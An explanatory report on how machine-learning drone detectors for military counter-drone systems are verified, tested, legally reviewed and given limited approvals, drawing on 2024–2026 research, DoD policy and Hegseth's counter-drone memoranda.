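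The team compared a YOLOv3 detector with Faster R-CNN. The two were similarly accurate, but Faster R-CNN was too slow, so the team chose a small version of YOLOv3. To avoid shrinking distant drones, the team cut each full-HD frame into eight overlapping tiles for the farthest zone and three larger tiles for the nearer zones.

Speed and traceability then conflicted during implementation. Code for an ordinary processor was easy to compare with the trained network but too slow. Code for a graphics processor was fast enough but relied on an Nvidia library that outsiders cannot inspect. The team therefore wrote its own version of the main calculation, which was slower than Nvidia's but, by the team's account, still met the 50-millisecond limit.

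Whether the whole detector met that limit depends on whether the limit applies to each tile or to the whole camera frame. Belcaid and colleagues appear to give the time per tile, which was 15 milliseconds in the fastest version, and they found no benefit from processing the tiles in batches. Three tiles would then take 45 milliseconds, and eight would take 120, more than twice the limit. Defining the limit per camera frame would have removed the ambiguity.

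The project showed that engineers can trace a path from operating conditions to data, model and code for an image-based detector. Earlier certification work on neural networks had included an aircraft collision-avoidance system with only five input numbers. But the paper gives no measured detection rate, so outsiders can't check whether the model met its 80% and 90% requirements. The team also left three problems for later: detecting when conditions leave the design domain, tracing the code through Nvidia's drivers and hardware, and finding an independent backup that doesn't use machine learning.

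The word "certified" in the title therefore describes an aim. In June 2024 the standard was still a draft, with a first public version expected in the second quarter of 2025. A supplier that claims to follow the standard should name the edition and list the steps it completed.

Military use adds problems of its own, because an enemy will look for conditions outside a system's design domain, which an airline can usually avoid. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus, considers how far the civil approach can serve military products. It points out that existing regulations did not cover the move from written rules to behaviour learned from data.

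*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) aligns assurance for ship cameras with AMLAS, a procedure for building a safety argument alongside a machine-learning component. The framework requires stronger assurance as people hand more control to the system. It also includes health monitoring and watchdogs, programs that react when another program stops responding.

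Murali, a safety engineer at Thales UK, used two methods to find hazards. STPA examines how a system's control actions can make it unsafe even when no part has broken. SOTIF covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but in an unsuitable environment, such as when a crew uses a detector designed for open sea beside a busy harbour. The framework is plausible, but the conference summary gives no results, so there is no public evidence that it catches more faults than ordinary testing.

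### What a proof can cover

Tests sample a few situations. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried.

In a toy network, let *d* be the brightness of a drone in a thermal picture and *b* the brightness of its background, both between 0 and 1:

score = 3 × max(0, *d* − *b*)

The network reports a drone when the score exceeds 0.5. With *d* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the score is 0.9. If noise can change each value by up to 0.05, *d* is at least 0.55 and *b* is at most 0.35, so the score is at least 0.6. This proves that the network will report the drone under all of the infinitely many possible changes within that range. If noise can change each value by up to 0.10, the lowest score is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the proof fails.

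A full-colour input of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values. Verification software for networks with such inputs often calculates upper and lower limits on the values in the network, layer by layer. These limits tend to be wider than the true range because the software does not keep track of how values vary together. If two values are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but software that treats them separately gets a range from −1 to 1. A failed proof can therefore mean that the detector has a weakness or that the calculated limits were too wide.

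Even a successful proof covers only pictures close to a chosen starting picture, so proofs around 200 test frames do not cover a drone in frame 201. Proving that a network is robust also does not show that it is correct, because a network that reports a drone in every picture is perfectly robust. The proof applies only to the calculation that the engineers analysed. If they later round the weights to 16 bits to save time, as Belcaid's team did, they have to account for the rounding error or repeat the proof.

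The claim "the detector recognises every drone" fails at an earlier stage, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that contain a drone. A precise rule for deciding which pixels show a drone would already be the detector that developers are trying to build. Some pictures don't contain enough information for any rule to work, because a gull at 900 m and a drone at 450 m can produce the same 12-pixel smudge.

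Engineers can prove more about the ordinary software around the network than about the network itself. For instance, they can prove that an interceptor's control program always breaks off after one second without a detection, or never commands a course across a stated boundary. Such proofs assume that the clock and the position sensor work. The proven behaviours limit the harm from a wrong detection, and engineers can prove them without showing that the detection is right.

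### When a score hides its own history

The evidence in an assurance case may also be misleading because of how it was produced. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, use the term "probability hacking" for adjusting data or measures, even unintentionally, in ways that make a model's accuracy look better than it is. The term is broader than p-hacking in statistics, which usually means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result.

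They illustrate the problem with two invented radar scenarios. In one, a start-up wins a civil security contract with a network trained and validated only on fixed-wing drones, and the system fails when an attacker uses a rotary-wing drone. In the other, a military buyer asks for 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trains the network on data collected in clear, dry weather, an employee manipulates the score, and the company refuses to reveal its research design after the sale. A hailstorm then triggers the system too early, and attackers destroy the base.

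A camera supplier could do something similar without falsifying any results. Suppose a detector finds the drone on 184 of 200 approaches in clear weather, 80 of 100 in drizzle and 60 of 100 in fog. Its overall score is 324 of 400, or 81%, which fails an 85% requirement. If the supplier then removes the fog approaches as "outside normal operation", the detector passes with 264 of 300, or 88%.

Janssens and Middeldorp want developers to register the research design in advance, including later updates. A supplier who had registered the fog flights could not quietly drop them. They also argue that registration would be fairer to commanders, because it would leave a record of who decided what. Without that record, a court might blame a commander for trusting a bad system when the fault lay in a purchase the commander did not control.

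The argument is strongest on incentives, since a buyer who rewards one number encourages suppliers to optimise for that number. But registration cannot expose an employee who falsifies results, and a supplier could honestly register a test without rotary-wing drones. A sealed test owned by the buyer would probably have caught both failures without revealing trade secrets, provided it included rotary-wing drones and bad weather. Buyers need both registration and a sealed test, because registration records how the supplier chose its evidence and the sealed test checks the outcome.

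Janssens and Middeldorp also write that the level of accuracy matters less than whether people can trust the figure. That goes too far for a depot. A trustworthy figure of 40% would help a commander plan, but a system with that accuracy would still let most of the drones through.

### What the rules ask for

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An interceptor would normally be semi-autonomous if its pilot chooses the target and a vision model flies the last seconds. That label depends on the tracker staying on the chosen drone, so tests in which two drones cross matter for the interceptor's legal category as well as its performance.

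The 2023 edition requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires verification, validation and realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from the operator. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work.

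The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some systems that defend staffed sites against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only objects, not people, as targets. A counter-drone system at a depot could qualify, but it would still need testing and a legal review.

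This policy may be changing. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, mentions a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also from Bloomberg, describes a separate April revision of targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the basic terms are in dispute.

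Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions separately requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It does not require a particular test method, a minimum score or publication of the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

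The words "some or all" make test conditions important. A lawyer needs to know whether a crew can direct the weapon at a military target and what happens when the weapon makes an error. An interceptor that confuses drones with light aircraft in haze might be lawful to use over a closed range but unlawful near a civilian flight path. Test results broken down by target and weather help the lawyer distinguish these cases much more than an average detection rate does.

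Janssens and Middeldorp warn against demanding proof early in development that a system can distinguish between civilian and military objects. Because distinction depends on the context of use, they argue, such a demand can stop useful work and create false confidence. This is a fair objection to judging a model on its own, but it is weaker once an army has chosen the weapon, the site and the crew, since the context is then known.

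Other guidance is not binding. In 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed principles saying that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons that use emerging technologies. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI, which contains the annex on dataset checks, is offered as "food for thought" for ministries and industry. Staff of Airbus, Thales and MBDA, which sell military systems, helped to write it.

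One of the white paper's recommendations is to manage a transition towards more runtime assurance, meaning checks that run while the system is in use. For a detector, these could include a contrast alarm or a comparison with radar. Runtime checks are suited to conditions that no test team could list beforehand, but they need tests of their own, because a monitor that fails to detect fog gives false reassurance.

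### When delay counts as a risk

On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone equipment. He wrote that the department would not let "self-imposed restrictions" hold up its defences against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Speed matters because a unit without a working detector is unprotected while officials review documents. If the enemy changes its drones in the meantime, a system that passes every test may not protect anyone.

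ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists four barriers: radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews, legal reviews and permission to connect systems to military networks. None of these tests whether a camera finds drones. The military could therefore remove much of the delay without cutting any test flights. Hegseth also wrote that a purchase is not a success until people can use the equipment lawfully and safely.

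The memorandum also says that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days after the necessary information arrives. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to JIATF-401, the task force that also issued the common guidelines for trials. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the version of 5 November tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The reports mention no duty to explain an approval. If none exists, an official with thin evidence would find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it. Requiring officials to record the "risk of action" in the same form would correct this imbalance.

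*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary of the official release, notes that the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or service members. The memorandum also leaves the existing rules for operating counter-drone systems in place.

The argument against skipping a test is that the risk from the remaining uncertainty falls on people who did not make the decision: the crew that relies on the alarm, the pilot of a friendly aircraft and the people under the debris. A poor detector can also be worse than none if the crew trusts the screen and stops watching the sky.

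A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a new system, if it works, stops three more drones a month than the present defences. If it has a serious flaw, it stops one fewer and causes an attack on a friendly aircraft every two months. The commander counts such an attack as 20 times as bad as one drone getting through, so a flawed system costs the equivalent of 11 drones a month. Suppose also that the unit will know by the end of the month whether the system works, from tests if it waits or from experience if it does not. With *g* as the probability that the system works, using it now is better than waiting if

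3*g* > 11 × (1 − *g*)

That requires *g* to be above 0.79. If the commander counts the mistaken attack as only four times as bad, 0.5 is enough. So people who agree on every test result can still disagree about speed because they weigh the errors differently.

Short tests can also quickly change *g*, the probability that the system works. Suppose the commander starts with *g* at 60%, and that a working system finds 99% of drones while a flawed one finds 80%. A working system passes 29 flights in a row about 75% of the time, and a flawed one about 0.15% of the time. If the system passes all 29 flights, which take roughly five hours, *g* rises to over 99%. But if the flaw appears only against wet trees and all 29 flights take place against a clear sky, both systems pass equally often and *g* stays at 60%.

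The memorandum's rule on reusing approvals raises the same issue. If one service has already cleared a configuration or a test result, another facing the same threat must use that documentation to speed up its own decision. Reuse makes sense for explosive safety or radio interference, which change little between similar sites. It is riskier for a vision model, because a detector that passed in a desert has not been tested at the depot's forest edge. Services also need not repeat a weapons safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. For a vision system, retraining the model or replacing the lens should count as material until tests show otherwise.

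The extent of legal review also depends on how a system is used. Hegseth wants to spare equipment that is not a weapon, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. A camera that only alerts a crew fits that description. If an update later lets the camera's vision model steer an interceptor, the model becomes part of a weapon, and the earlier light review no longer covers its use.

Inside the United States, civil aviation authorities take part in the decision to deploy. On 9 November 2026, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone technology. Singsit (2026), in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*, reports that it includes a process for evaluating technologies before deployment. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology,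 Aviation Safety* reports that the agencies will coordinate technical requirements, field tests and data sharing.

The FAA will assess safety risks, recommend ways to reduce them and supply data on unsafe conditions. It can also restrict airspace if it wants more protection, as it did in Texas in February. According to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), the agencies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders cannot check which tests it requires or what counts as a pass. The agreement's announced purpose is to protect aircraft and their navigation equipment. A system could do that and still miss half the drones, so the military has to judge detection for itself.

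### Permission with limits

An approval can be limited. Under Hegseth's memorandum, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. A limited approval lets the unit rely on the detector only where the evidence is good. For the depot, the limits might look like this.

| Limit | Condition | How the unit enforces it | What can still go wrong |
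|---|---|---|---|
| Site | This depot, with the tested camera | A new site needs new flights | A new building changes the background |
| Target | Multirotor and fixed-wing drones of the tested sizes | A second sensor watches for other types | The enemy sends something else |
| Weather | Daylight, no rain | A rain sensor and a contrast alarm alert the crew | Rain starts during an approach |
| Human control | The detector alerts, a person decides | The software cannot launch an interceptor | A tired crew confirms a gull |
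| Time | 60 days | The approval lapses without new results | Officials renew it out of habit |

The unit can keep the first limit by leaving the camera where it is, but it cannot enforce the second, the target limit, because the enemy chooses the drone. That limit shows the commander what the evidence covers, and the unit still needs some defence against everything else. The unit also cannot keep drones away from the forest edge, so it has to post an observer or add a sensor facing the trees.

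Weather limits on a detector's use work only if someone notices in time that the weather has changed. With a drone 15 seconds away, a crew cannot look up whether the detector is approved for drizzle. The screen should show when conditions are outside those approved for the detector, and the crew should have practised what to do next.

Restricting the software's authority often adds the most safety for the least delay. At 0.56 false alarms an hour, the detector raises about seven in a 12-hour day. As alerts, they take the crew a minute or two to check. If each one launched an interceptor, a unit with ten interceptors would run out on the second day, and each launch would put a fast aircraft in the air for no reason. The same detector could therefore be approved as an alerting tool within days but need months of further evidence before it may start an attack. This follows the principle in Murali's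 naval framework that more autonomy requires more assurance.

An approval that relies on a human decision should specify what the operator sees besides the model's picture, such as a radar track or the positions of friendly drones, and how long the operator's check may take. If a drone is too fast for the operator to finish the check, the approval relies on a safeguard that doesn't work. The unit then has to detect drones farther out or seek approval for a system that acts under supervision, which requires stronger evidence.

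A time limit gives the unit a reason to collect the missing evidence. On rainy days during the 60 days, the depot's team could fly a total of 59 approaches in front of wet trees, which would take about ten hours in total. If the detector finds every drone, the unit can extend the approval to those conditions. If it misses several, the observer stays. If it hardly rains, the team will have learned nothing about wet trees, and 60 days without incident would not justify removing the limit.
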